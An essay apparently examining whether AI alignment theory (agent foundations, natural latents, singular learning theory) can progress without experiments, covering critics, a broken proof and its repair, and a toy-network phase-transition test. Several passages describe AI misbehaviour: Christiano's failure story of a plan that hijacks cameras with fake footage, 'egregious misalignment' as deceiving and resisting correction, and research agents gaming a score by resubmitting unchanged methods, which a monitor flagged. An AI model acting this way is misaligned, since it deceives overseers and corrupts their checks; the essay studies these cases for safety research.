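Other readers argued over whether the criticism is fair even to string theory. One defended it as a leading theory because it accounts for everything physicists currently observe. Another had the impression that countless string theories do this, with no way to choose among them. Mitchell Porter explained that many versions contain the known particles and forces, but typically also contain a lot that nobody has seen. The real test is whether a version gives the right masses and interaction strengths, which are hard to calculate,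 though physicists are getting better at it.

That exchange reveals two differences between the fields. String theorists know which numbers they have to match, because other physicists have measured them to many decimal places, while theorists of agency have no such list. But agents are much easier to observe than the Planck scale, which could be reached directly only with collisions at about 10¹⁵ times the energy of those at the Large Hadron Collider. People are everywhere, and language models are cheap to run. If Altair's subject is agency in general, he has less excuse than a string theorist for going without data.

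### The earlier critics

Similar doubts about MIRI's research are at least a decade old. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, asked academics and its own advisers to review MIRI's papers. It judged the output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and gave MIRI $500,000. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, doubted that MIRI's formalisms would apply to the first advanced AI systems and noted that few AI researchers advocated for the work. Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant, partly because a machine learning researcher thought very highly of a MIRI paper on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. None of these judgements was based on measuring any agent.

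Richard Ngo raised the more basic question of what sort of thing intelligence is. A wiki page, *Something like realism about rationality*, dates his phrase "realism about rationality" to September 2018. A realist in this sense thinks that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise equation, whereas an organism's fitness, though indispensable to biology, has no simple formula because it depends on the whole animal and its surroundings. Ngo thought the history of science justified optimism about mathematical description in general, but he expected intelligence to be harder than average to describe because human minds and neural networks are both so messy. He later described the central disagreement as being about how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence can teach us about the systems we are likely to build.

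Abram Demski of MIRI replied that giving up realism about rationality would hardly change his view of MIRI's research. Another defender did not believe in a true rationality either, but was still confused about agency and thought safety work was fairly hopeless while that confusion lasted. According to the wiki page, people also disagreed about what the dispute was.

A more technical exchange concerned whether messy brains rule out a simple theory. Defenders of the research pointed out that biologists study evolution with mathematical models even though organisms are messy. A sceptic answered that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The schoolbook method of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. Methods that take about *n*^2.8 steps are more complicated, and those that take about *n*^2.4 are far more complicated still. The reply was that the simple method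 is good enough for anyone who only wants a polynomial number of steps. So a simple theory might describe what all competent agents have in common and still leave out most of what makes a particular agent good at its job, which could be a serious omission for safety.

The defenders' appeal to confusion explains why someone would want a theory, but it does not answer the selection argument, because a person can replace confusion with a clear but mistaken view.

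### Why Ngo changed sides

Ngo has since come round to nearly the position he had criticised. He was about halfway there in the AXRP interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), where he noted that the industrial revolution began before anyone had a precise concept of energy. He hoped that intelligence would eventually get a precise concept, as energy, computation and information had. He put more trust in the intuition that bigger brains and faster thinking simply make a creature better at many things. In his 2025 reply to Altair's critic, he basically endorsed a view very close to realism about rationality.

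His reasons are clearest in the discussion of his August 2026 post, *What Just Happened? A Retrospective of AI Alignment*. A reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any theory of it must rest on absurd simplifications. Someone, apparently Ngo, replied that people could have said the same of motion before Newton and of life before Darwin, and that the greatest theories compress the world more than almost anyone could imagine beforehand. On this view, a messy subject is hard to tell from one that nobody yet understands, and betting that a subject is messy has turned out badly in many fields. Another reader added that only a few people have seriously tried to find such a theory of intelligence, compared with the effort that has gone into improving neural networks.

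This is a good reply to anyone who is sure that no simple theory exists. It is weaker evidence that one does, because Newton and Darwin come from the same list of famous successes that the critic complained about, and Ngo's reply concedes that some fields have stayed messy. It also doesn't show that theorists can do without data, since Newton had Kepler's laws and Darwin had spent decades working with specimens and pigeon breeders. Ngo is looking for a theory of agents as collections of smaller interacting agents, and he wants it to yield new predictions about how AI systems behave. He has changed his mind about whether a simple theory exists, which is a separate question from whether anyone could recognise it without tests.

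The same discussion contains a more practical defence. MIRI's plan began with understanding agents rather than spending money and computing power on systems nobody understood, so it "failed gracefully". If a theory drifts before anyone has built on it, the drift wastes some researchers' time. But the theory is meant to help engineers judge whether a system is safe, and drift could do much more harm if they relied on it to declare a dangerous system safe.

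### Bacon's two roads

In 1620 Francis Bacon contrasted jumping from a few particulars straight to the most general principles with working up to them gradually. The reader of *The Plan* who accuses John Wentworth of jumping is objecting to natural latents, Wentworth's mathematical definition of a good summary of a system. After several months studying language, the reader came to think that the definition lumps together things that differ in important ways. For instance, a particular rigid body is an object, whereas "tree" is a concept that covers a cluster of similar objects. Students of formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning, learn this distinction at the start.

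A second reader agreed, and compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy. This reader guessed that some 10,000 people in history had added at least as much as Wentworth to our understanding of concepts. The first reader thought that was far too harsh and would rank Wentworth third among philosophers of alignment, but admitted to not having followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024.

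Grouping unlike things together is sometimes right, as when Newton treated the Moon as a falling body like an apple. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as an apple on a tree, so if gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Moon should fall 1/3,600 as far in the same time. An apple falls about 4.9 metres in its first second, so the Moon should fall about 1.4 millimetres in a second, and its orbit does bend away from a straight line by about that much. A follower of Bacon who insisted on treating the heavens and the Earth separately until more cases had been collected would have missed the discovery, but without the figure for the Moon, nobody could have distinguished Newton's generalization from a bad one.

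Wentworth says in *The Plan* that if abstractions are natural, ordinary physical systems should exhibit them, so he can test his mathematics by seeing how it applies to many such systems. That is a feedback loop in outline, and the dispute is over whether the cases so far are numerous and varied enough. A theory can fit familiar cases well and still fail beyond them. Aristotle's physics, for example, would be a poor guide for a flight to the Moon, though a defence quoted by one commenter on Ngo's 2026 post calls it a correct approximation for objects moving through air or water near the Earth, where people spend their lives.

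### What drift would look like

Drift can feel like slow progress to the people doing the work. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted rings of swirling ether, the invisible fluid that physicists then believed filled space. The rings would be permanent, as atoms seemed to be, and different knots might be different elements. His friend Peter Guthrie Tait began classifying knots, partly in the hope of producing a table of the elements. The table of knots grew, and the mathematics helped found modern knot theory. But nobody derived the spectrum or weight of any element from a knot, and Thomson eventually gave up the idea.

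An observer in 1880 could have noticed that one list was growing and the other was not. Wentworth proposed much the same warning sign for his own programme. In a remark quoted by Altair's critic, he wrote that theory advancing faster than expected while practice advances more slowly is a possible sign that theory is "coming decoupled from reality". At the time he thought the gap was too small to worry about much. The critic notes that Wentworth later tried to build a practical product, an image editor, and failed, and complains that he still did not seem very worried. One failed product is weak evidence, since most products fail, but a long run of theorems without any successful application would be harder to explain away, because ordinary slow progress would hold back both lists.

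Missed forecasts are less informative. The Baconian reader also complains that Wentworth's progress looks small compared with his past statements about how close he was. But people on the right track are often late, so lateness mostly shows that a researcher estimates schedules poorly. It is more worrying if the researcher never revises the estimates in response.

A better sign would be how well old definitions fit new systems. The critic points out that the basic ideas of agent foundations took shape well before language models, and takes this as evidence that they no longer suit the systems people are building. If so, the theory stayed the same while AI changed. Altair would presumably answer that agency doesn't depend on architecture, so the change shouldn't matter. Researchers could test this by measuring how well definitions published in, say, 2014 or 2019 describe successive generations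 of AI models. If the models are becoming more like agents and the definitions are good, the fit should improve. If it gets worse, either the definitions are bad or the models are not becoming agents in the sense the theorists had in mind. Theorists would have to say in advance which they would conclude.

The critic's most direct accusation of drift is against Wentworth, who announced that he had a model of agents that resolved his own most pressing confusions about what human values are. According to the critic, many readers explained in detail why the model was incompatible with reality, and Wentworth carried on because it made sense within his mathematics. If that is accurate, readers detected the problem, and the feedback loop failed because Wentworth ignored their objections instead of revising the model. However, this is only one episode, and the account comes from an opponent.

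The testimony of insiders may count for more. One early contributor, whose result on programs that cooperate by proving facts about each other appeared in a published paper, wrote under *What Just Happened?* that agent foundations has little connection to the AI systems now being developed, and is "only" an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy. A field that had drifted would look like this to an honest participant, but so might an early field whose applications are decades away.

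The critics have shown that agent foundations has weak safeguards against drift, but not that it has drifted. To show that, they would have to compare the theory with real agents and find the gap growing, and none of them reports such a comparison. By their own argument, nobody can tell a good model from a bad one without measuring, so critics who have not measured can't tell either. The weak safeguards should still lower confidence in any particular definition of agency, and lower it further the longer theorists build on that definition without testing it.

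## Proofs, counterexamples and expert judgement as substitutes for experiment

Theorists reject many of their own ideas without measuring anything, and the better they are at this, the less the shortage of experiments matters for agent foundations. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described an unusually systematic way to do this. He proposes an algorithm for training an AI, looks for a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong, and revises or replaces the algorithm if he finds one.

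### Looking for a story in which the design fails

Christiano wants to prevent egregious misalignment, by which he means an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. The success of most methods depends on what neural networks happen to learn and how that changes as they grow. He looks for an algorithm that would work whatever those facts turn out to be. He can therefore reject a design without data if he finds one coherent case in which it fails.

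Christiano rejects one alignment design because he can describe a failure consistent with what he knows about the world, although he doesn't know if or when it would happen in practice. In this design, engineers train a model to predict what a system's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system searches for a plan whose video should rate highly. The failure arises if the first model represents the world more accurately than the raters do. Some possible plans secretly take control of the cameras and feed them fake footage. Because that footage can look better than any real future, the search picks one of those plans.

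His revision gives the raters AI assistants to point out consequences they would have missed. This fails if the predictor also tracks things no camera shows, such as the code running on someone's computer, and the assistants cannot access that knowledge. Another design searches only for models that people can understand. Christiano's first counterexample to it was an AI that simulates the world atom by atom, but this turned out to be impossible because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a scene that includes itself. He then found a more modest counterexample, which he thought could probably happen, in which the AI uses concepts less fine-grained than atoms but still alien to people. He rejected two designs and one counterexample by reasoning alone.

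The method misses any failure that nobody thinks of. According to *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, accounts of this loop lack detail about what a researcher does besides "propose solutions" and "generate counterexamples", so failure to find a counterexample may only reflect the searchers' lack of imagination. Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm that survives this process at 25 to 50 per cent. Even if one were found, he expected surprises in experiments and thought somebody would have to measure quantities such as whether the safe version of a system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as the unsafe one. The method can also be too strict, since it discards designs that would have worked on every network anyone actually trains.

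Imaginary counterexamples are better suited to testing designs than descriptions. An engineer can require a design to work for every network that could exist, in which case an imaginary exception counts against it. A theorist who believes that real networks share certain concepts is making a claim only about networks that do exist, so an imaginary exception does not refute it. Definitions are somewhere in between. The five-and-ten problem is imaginary, but it refuted a proposed definition of choice because the definition was supposed to cover such cases.

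Christiano admits that "plausible" is a vague standard and compares his method to the beginnings of modern cryptography. Cryptographers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security, under which an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no practical help in working out its contents. Those definitions did not cover how long a device takes to do its calculations, and in 1996 Paul Kocher showed that these timings alone could reveal a real device's secret keys.

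### A theorem that broke

In Wentworth's own programme, theorists recently caught an error in a proof. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different hidden variables, and they prove conditions under which one agent's variables must be a function of the other's. One condition, redundancy, requires each part of a system to reveal the variable by itself. In an example from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, the first 500 and the last 500 of a thousand die rolls each give roughly the same information about the die's bias.

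Suppose someone throws away the bias and draws a replacement at random from the values that the last 500 rolls make likely. The replacement depends on those rolls alone, but one would expect the first 500 to reveal nearly as much about it. In the summer of 2025 Wentworth and Lorell, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, offered a proof that this is true in general, and that the error grows by a factor of at most nine. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

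KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)],

which is the cost of predicting with the distribution Q when P is the true one.

Their proof began by shrinking all the errors at once by replacing the variable, most of the time, with a constant that carries no information. They argued that KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when the errors are tiny, so ordinary geometry applies. Three steps of length √ε cover a distance of at most 3√ε, so the squared distance is at most 9ε.

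Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, working through the proof for a project at Altair's group Dovetail, hoped to improve on the bound of nine. They looked for numerical support first, and found a case in which the error grew more than tenfold. One of them was "totally convinced" that this was a numerical error and spent a day trying to trace it in the code, because the two had checked the proof and felt confident of every step. The suspicion was reasonable because in such cases nearly all the probability sits on one outcome and the others can be as unlikely as 10⁻⁹⁰, while ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen digits and rounds 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰ to 1. But the case still held when they switched to software that handles the algebra symbolically.

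The mistake was in the step that shrank the probabilities. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance only when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. Dividing 0.4 and 0.1 by a thousand reduces the difference between them to 0.0003, but one is still four times the other, and the formula depends on that ratio. Further work produced examples in which the error grows without limit, so replacing nine with a larger number would not work.

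Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples but had blamed numerical error. When Gillen and Harwood showed otherwise, Wentworth and Lorell accepted the result almost at once and wrote that they were more than 80 per cent sure it was a fatal flaw for "a pretty big chunk" of their theory. They proposed a new conjecture, Lorell refuted its most general form numerically, and they proved a narrower form with help from a language model. About two weeks after the news of the counterexample, Lorell (2025) published a repair in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. It covers both redundancy and mediation, the other condition on natural latents, and none of the errors after resampling exceeds five times the sum of the original errors. Lorell tested the new bound with random examples and a hill-climbing search for the worst case,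 and a reader had an AI model write another search, but none of these tests found a counterexample.

This is a feedback loop with all four links, completed in weeks without any trained network. It worked because the theorem made an exact claim about every possible distribution, so a computer could test it on particular ones. Another way to check a proof is to prove the same result differently, since two different arguments are unlikely to contain the same mistake. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* does this for the first theorem of the 2025 paper.

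### Validity and relevance

The repair required a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each of two distributions with their average, and corresponds to how much a single sample reveals about which distribution it came from. Lorell was not sure whether the whole theory should switch to it, and wanted a better justification for the choice. One reader defended KL divergence, arguing that it measures how much worse a mind predicts when it uses the wrong model, so minds should prefer concepts that keep it low.

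The choice of measure matters most for rare events. Suppose an accident has a one in a thousand chance of happening, and two models assign it probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion. By KL divergence, the second model is more than twice as far from the truth as the first. By Jensen–Shannon divergence, it is only about 1 per cent further. Someone who worries about rare disasters might well prefer KL divergence, for which the theorem is false. The new proof doesn't establish which measure is right.

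A proof assistant has the same limitation. Lean, the best known of these programs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms and definitions, so it would have rejected the faulty step in the 2025 theorem. People used to write such proofs laboriously by hand, but AI now does much of the work. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. That month the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), mentioned a claimed Lean proof made with Anthropic's model Claude and promised to cover it the following week.

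Hilbert's decision problem and the Riemann hypothesis both came with agreed statements, but theorists of agency still have no agreed statement of their problem. A valid proof can also be vacuous. For example, the proof assistant Lean will accept a proof that every even prime above two is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Proving that every agent of a certain type is safe would be just as easy if no agent could meet the definition of that type.

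Proofs that are easy to produce should still help theorists choose between definitions. A theorist with a new definition of a goal could learn its main consequences overnight, and drop it if one of them were absurd. But any definition without absurd consequences could then quickly collect hundreds of theorems, so the number of theorems would be even weaker evidence of a field's progress. Automated proofs about knots, for example, would have lengthened Tait's table without bringing it any closer to explaining the chemical elements.

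### Research with a score

If AI can take over proving theorems, it might also take over the harder job of deciding which theorems are worth proving. The evidence so far comes from more practical safety research, where results depend heavily on whether someone has defined a score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model with it, received a score and tried again. The score was based on three to five tests. On each test, the method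 was credited with the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, so closing 40 per cent of one gap and 90 per cent of another would count as 60 per cent, and a method that made no improvement on one of the tests would score zero overall.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single test, the improvement did not carry over, so a good score on its own was a poor guide. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

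Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average, and agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. However, the researchers had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favours them even if part of the scoring is luck. Chen and colleagues therefore decline to treat it as a direct comparison. Because only the agents had a feedback loop, their win is better evidence for the value of feedback than for the superiority of machine ideas.

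Theorists should copy one feature of the design. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it, and the system froze the text before the agent saw any score, so the agent could not change its stated reasons to fit the outcome.

Chen and colleagues also point out that agents have nothing to improve where no test exists. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls jobs with an easily checked number "number-go-up tasks" and expects people to keep deciding which numbers are worth raising. frmsaul thinks some questions are hard to turn into a number, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Answering that question is much of the purpose of foundational theory.

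### How far experts agree on what is promising

Without a score, researchers fall back on judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) reports how well AI models could predict the judgements of people who work on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that the same researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both.

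The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so Fable 5's result is at the edge of what chance could produce. The other leading models that Baig and colleagues tested all scored within that range. The models may have fallen short partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent.

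The human figures matter more for theory. Before discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent among those who felt strongly confident, and to 77 per cent when Baig and colleagues also excluded close calls. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Another objected that the models had no chance to discuss the proposals, and a member of the team accepted that the fairer comparison was with pairs of researchers after a discussion.

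Recordings of the conversations show why people disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In 21 per cent, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. In 23 per cent, the largest identified group, they had different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Discussion can reveal these differences in expectation, but settling them takes an experiment.

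Agreement also doesn't show that a judgement is right, and nobody carried out the 50 proposals in the test to see whether the preferred ones led to better research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes a little closer to an independent standard by comparing proposals that AI models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but seldom arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the published work, with the largest gap in expected chance of success. But the standard is still what researchers chose to do, so if a field were drifting in the wrong direction, a model that drifted with it would score better.

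Political science shows a similar split between carrying out research and choosing what to research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

All the proposals in *TASTE* were for empirical work, where a reader can picture the result that would count as success. Experts are unlikely to agree more readily about definitions of agency, though no one has run the same exercise on them. A senior theorist's view that a definition is promising may well be better than nothing, but 53 per cent agreement in an easier field is a poor basis for letting such views replace a test. The experiment also suggests a simple improvement, in which theorists score each other's definitions separately and record their confidence before discussing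 them.

Some theorists can measure their progress numerically. ARC is working on estimating a neural network's average output from its parameters, without running it on a large sample of inputs. It compares its methods with sampling, whose error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs. ARC's guiding principle is that, for any architecture and any degree of precision, some method that works from the parameters does at least as well as sampling. It already has an algorithm that does better for multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest types of network. However, the principle concerns performance averaged over networks with random parameters, while the networks people worry about are trained. Sampling also provides a correct answer to check an estimate against, and nobody has anything similar for checking a definition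 of an agent.

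## A predicted phase transition and its test in a toy network

Singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian learner, as it receives more data, will abandon one kind of solution for another at certain sample sizes. Sampling can check this prediction, and in a small enough network, theorists can calculate roughly where the switch should come. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) ran the founding test on a network with 18 parameters in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. A system could behave quite differently after such a switch. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, Watanabe (2024) counts these switches among the problems for alignment because they make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

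### From the posterior to the free energy

A Bayesian learner never settles on a single setting of a network's parameters. It begins with a prior φ(*w*), a probability distribution over all possible settings *w*, and reweights it as data arrive. The loss *L*(*w*) is the average, over the *n* data points so far, of minus the logarithm of the probability that setting *w* gave to each point. A setting that made the data likely therefore has a low loss. The reweighted distribution, or posterior, is

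p(*w* | data) = exp(−*nL*(*w*)) φ(*w*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the total of exp(−*nL*(*w*)) φ(*w*) over all settings, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Z* is also the probability that the model as a whole gives the data. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, *F* = −log *Z*. All logarithms here are natural ones.

Because *n* multiplies the loss, small differences in accuracy soon become large differences in probability. If one setting has a loss 0.02 lower than another, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of about 7 after 100 data points and nearly 500 million after 1,000. The posterior probability of a region of settings also depends on its size, so a large region can outweigh a smaller, more accurate one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) expresses this trade-off through the free energy, which equals the average total loss across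 the posterior plus the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior. A good fit to the data lowers the first term but raises the second if only a tiny part of parameter space fits that well.

To compare solutions, theorists divide parameter space into regions and calculate a free energy for each. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−*F*), so the region with the lowest free energy has the largest share. If its free energy is 3 units below that of the next-lowest region, it has about twenty times as much probability.

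Let *w*\* be the setting with the lowest loss in some region. A setting whose loss is higher by ε has exp(−*n*ε) times the weight of *w*\* after *n* data points, so only settings within about 1/*n* of the lowest loss still contribute much weight. The region's total weight is roughly exp(−*nL*(*w*\*)) multiplied by the volume of those settings. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast that volume shrinks as *n* grows.

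### The LLC as a rate of shrinking

Write *V*(ε) for the volume of settings near *w*\* whose loss exceeds the best by no more than ε. The LLC is the power λ in

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ

as ε becomes very small, where *c* is a constant. The full definition, which Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, reproduces, includes a further factor of (−log ε)^(*m*−1), where *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity. When *m* is 1, this factor disappears.

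One-parameter examples show what λ means. If the loss near its minimum is *w*², the values of *w* whose loss is within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so their volume is 2√ε and the LLC is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, it is flatter near the minimum, the volume shrinks only as the fourth root of ε, and the LLC is ¼. Making ε ten thousand times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 but the second by only 10. A solution with a low LLC is simple in the sense that the learner doesn't have to specify its parameters as precisely.

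In classical statistics, every parameter matters and a model with *d* parameters has an LLC of *d*/2. Neural networks usually have a lower LLC, because many changes to their parameters leave the function unchanged. For example, a network might map 100 numbers to 10 and back to 100, using two matrices with 2,000 entries in total. Multiplying one matrix by an invertible 10-by-10 matrix and the other by its inverse doesn't change the function, so 100 directions in parameter space have no effect. When both matrices have full rank, the LLC is 950 instead of 1,000.

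Setting ε to 1/*n* in the volume formula gives a surviving volume proportional to *n*^(−λ). The region's weight is therefore about exp(−*nL*(*w*\*)) × *n*^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives

free energy ≈ *n* × loss + LLC × log *n*.

This is the short form of Watanabe's free energy formula. The rigorous version also has a log log *n* term and a remainder that stays bounded as *n* grows. Watanabe's proof uses a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka, which guarantees a change of coordinates that turns even a very irregular valley into a product of simple powers. The valley's volume can then be calculated.

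For most networks nobody can calculate the LLC by hand, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start at *w*\* and let the parameters take a random walk, in which each step combines a push towards lower loss, some noise and a weak pull back towards the start. They also divide the push from the data by log *n*, so that the walk can roam more widely. If the region contains many settings nearly as good as *w*\*, the walk can wander without raising the loss much. The estimate is

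(average of *nL* along the walk − *nL*(*w*\*)) / log *n*.

A walk can also leave the region for one with lower loss, which may make the estimate negative, even though a true LLC is never negative.

### Why more data favours complex solutions

Suppose solution A is simple but inaccurate, and solution B is accurate but has a higher LLC. When *n* goes from 100 to 10,000, the loss term in the formula grows a hundredfold while log *n* only doubles. With little data, B's advantage in accuracy is too small to pay for its extra complexity, and A holds more of the posterior. With enough data, the accuracy outweighs everything else. The lead changes hands where the two free energies are equal, which happens when

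*n* / log *n* = (LLC of B − LLC of A) / (loss of A − loss of B).

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) classifies such a switch as a first-order phase transition, like the boiling of water. At the crossover, most of the probability moves from one region to another, which may be far away, without passing through the settings in between.

*Programs as Singularities* (2025) concludes that when a learner infers a program from examples of its behaviour, a wrong program can hold more of the posterior than a correct one if it is simpler and fits the data fairly well. This can happen at small and moderate sample sizes. Watanabe points out that the region with the most posterior mass need not be the one that predicts new data best.

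The derivation's weak point is that the formula becomes accurate as *n* goes to infinity, but a crossover happens at a finite *n*. Proof alone may not establish whether a few hundred data points are enough for the formula to hold in a given network. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which gave them something to test.

### A network whose solutions are polygons

They chose a network from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who had built it to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. In the version Chen and colleagues used, each input is a list of six numbers. One of the six, picked at random, has a value between 0 and 1, and the rest are zero. The network squeezes the list into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original six:

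output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix *W* has two rows and six columns, one column for each feature, so one can draw each feature as an arrow in the plane. The six numbers in *b*, called biases, shift the outputs up or down.

The arrows must share two dimensions, so they interfere. When feature 1 is active, the network multiplies arrow 1 by the feature's value, which also produces some signal along every arrow pointing in a similar direction. A negative bias cancels weak interference but also distorts the true signal. In the good solutions, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

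In the 6-gon, all six features have an arrow. An input of 1 comes back as about 1.13, with each neighbouring feature wrongly reading about 0.25, and an input of 0.5 comes back as only about 0.25. In the 5-gon, the network ignores one feature but reproduces the others more accurately. An input of 1 comes back as 1.09, with neighbours at 0.14, and an input of 0.5 comes back as 0.40. The 6-gon is still more accurate overall, with an average squared error of 0.04819 against 0.06874 for the 5-gon. Most of the 5-gon's error comes from the ignored feature.

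Chen and colleagues proved that these polygons are critical points of the loss, where the slope is zero in every direction, and catalogued 18 families of them. For the most relevant solutions, they could calculate the LLC by counting free directions, along which the parameters can change without affecting the output. Rotating the 6-gon around its centre doesn't change the output, so one of the 18 parameter directions is free, and the LLC is half of the remaining 17, or 8.5. The 5-gon has three more free directions, because the unused feature's arrow and bias can also vary, so its LLC is 7. A variant called the 5⁺-gon gives the unused feature a bias of 1/12, the feature's average value. This reduces the loss slightly, to 0.06180, but fixes the three extra free directions, which raises the LLC to 8.5.

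The formula therefore implies that the 5-gon should dominate with little data and the 6-gon with more. Their LLCs differ by 1.5 and their losses by 0.02055, so the crossover comes where *n* / log *n* is about 73, at *n* = 445. The 5⁺-gon should never dominate, because at every *n* the formula ranks the 5-gon or the 6-gon above it.

### What the samples showed

Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior to find out where it actually concentrates. They used a normal prior and the No-U-Turn Sampler, a standard algorithm that explores a distribution by simulating motion across it. For each sample size they generated ten datasets, and for each dataset they ran six separate chains, which together gave 3,000 samples. They sorted the samples by counting how many arrows lay at the corners of the overall shape and how many biases were positive. Because this method misclassifies some samples, they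 also grouped similar samples on a map and inspected examples from each group.

The 5-gon dominated at *n* = 500 and the 6-gon at *n* = 700, with the switch between 600 and 700. The 5⁺-gon appeared only as a small minority. Versions of the network with fewer features also behaved as the theory implies. With four features, the square, which reconstructs every input perfectly, dominated at every sample size. With five, the posterior switched from the square to the pentagon.

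The five-feature case is a looser test than it seems. The loss is not smooth at the square, so the square's LLC depends on the direction of approach, and Chen and colleagues list values of 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5. With their constants, the formula gives a crossover anywhere from about 190 to 380 data points, depending on the LLC value used.

The samples are reliable only over a limited range of dataset sizes. Below about 400 data points, the six-feature posterior is so spread out that many samples don't resemble any particular polygon. At *n* = 4,000, the chains got stuck near their starting points, so the count of 6-gons mostly reflected where the chains had started. The sampler fails at the large sample sizes where the formula should be most accurate.

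### The constant and the missing half

The observed switch came later than 445 data points. Chen and colleagues predicted a switch at 601 by adding a constant to each polygon's free energy. Their prior gives more weight to small parameters, so it penalises the 6-gon, which has more and longer arrows than the 5-gon. The penalty is half the sum of the squared parameters, which is 6.378 for the 6-gon and at least 3.624 for the 5-gon. The difference of 2.754 delays the switch to the 6-gon by about 150 data points.

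The penalty is only part of the bounded remainder in Watanabe's formula, which also depends on how steeply the loss curves around each polygon and how much room the free directions provide. Chen and colleagues say these lower-order terms are not well understood and assume that the prior contributes most. Near the crossover, each unit of error in the constant moves the predicted switch by about 55 data points, so an omitted term of size 2 would be enough to move it out of the observed range.

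A second problem is that the calculation omits a factor of one half. The paper defines the probability of a data point as proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), so the loss in the free energy formula should be half the squared error, but the calculation uses the full squared error. The 5-gon's tabulated loss of 0.06874 confirms this. The ignored feature is active in one input out of six, and its squared value then averages ⅓, so it contributes 1/18, or 0.0556, to the loss. That leaves a plausible 0.013 for the other five features, whereas half the tabulated loss would be less than the ignored feature's contribution alone. Yet the paper's description of the sampling refers to the probability that includes the half.

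The half matters because it halves the 6-gon's advantage in accuracy without changing the difference in LLC. The formula then gives these crossovers:

| Loss in the formula | Constant left out | Constant from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Full squared error | 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error | 1,010 | 1,317 |

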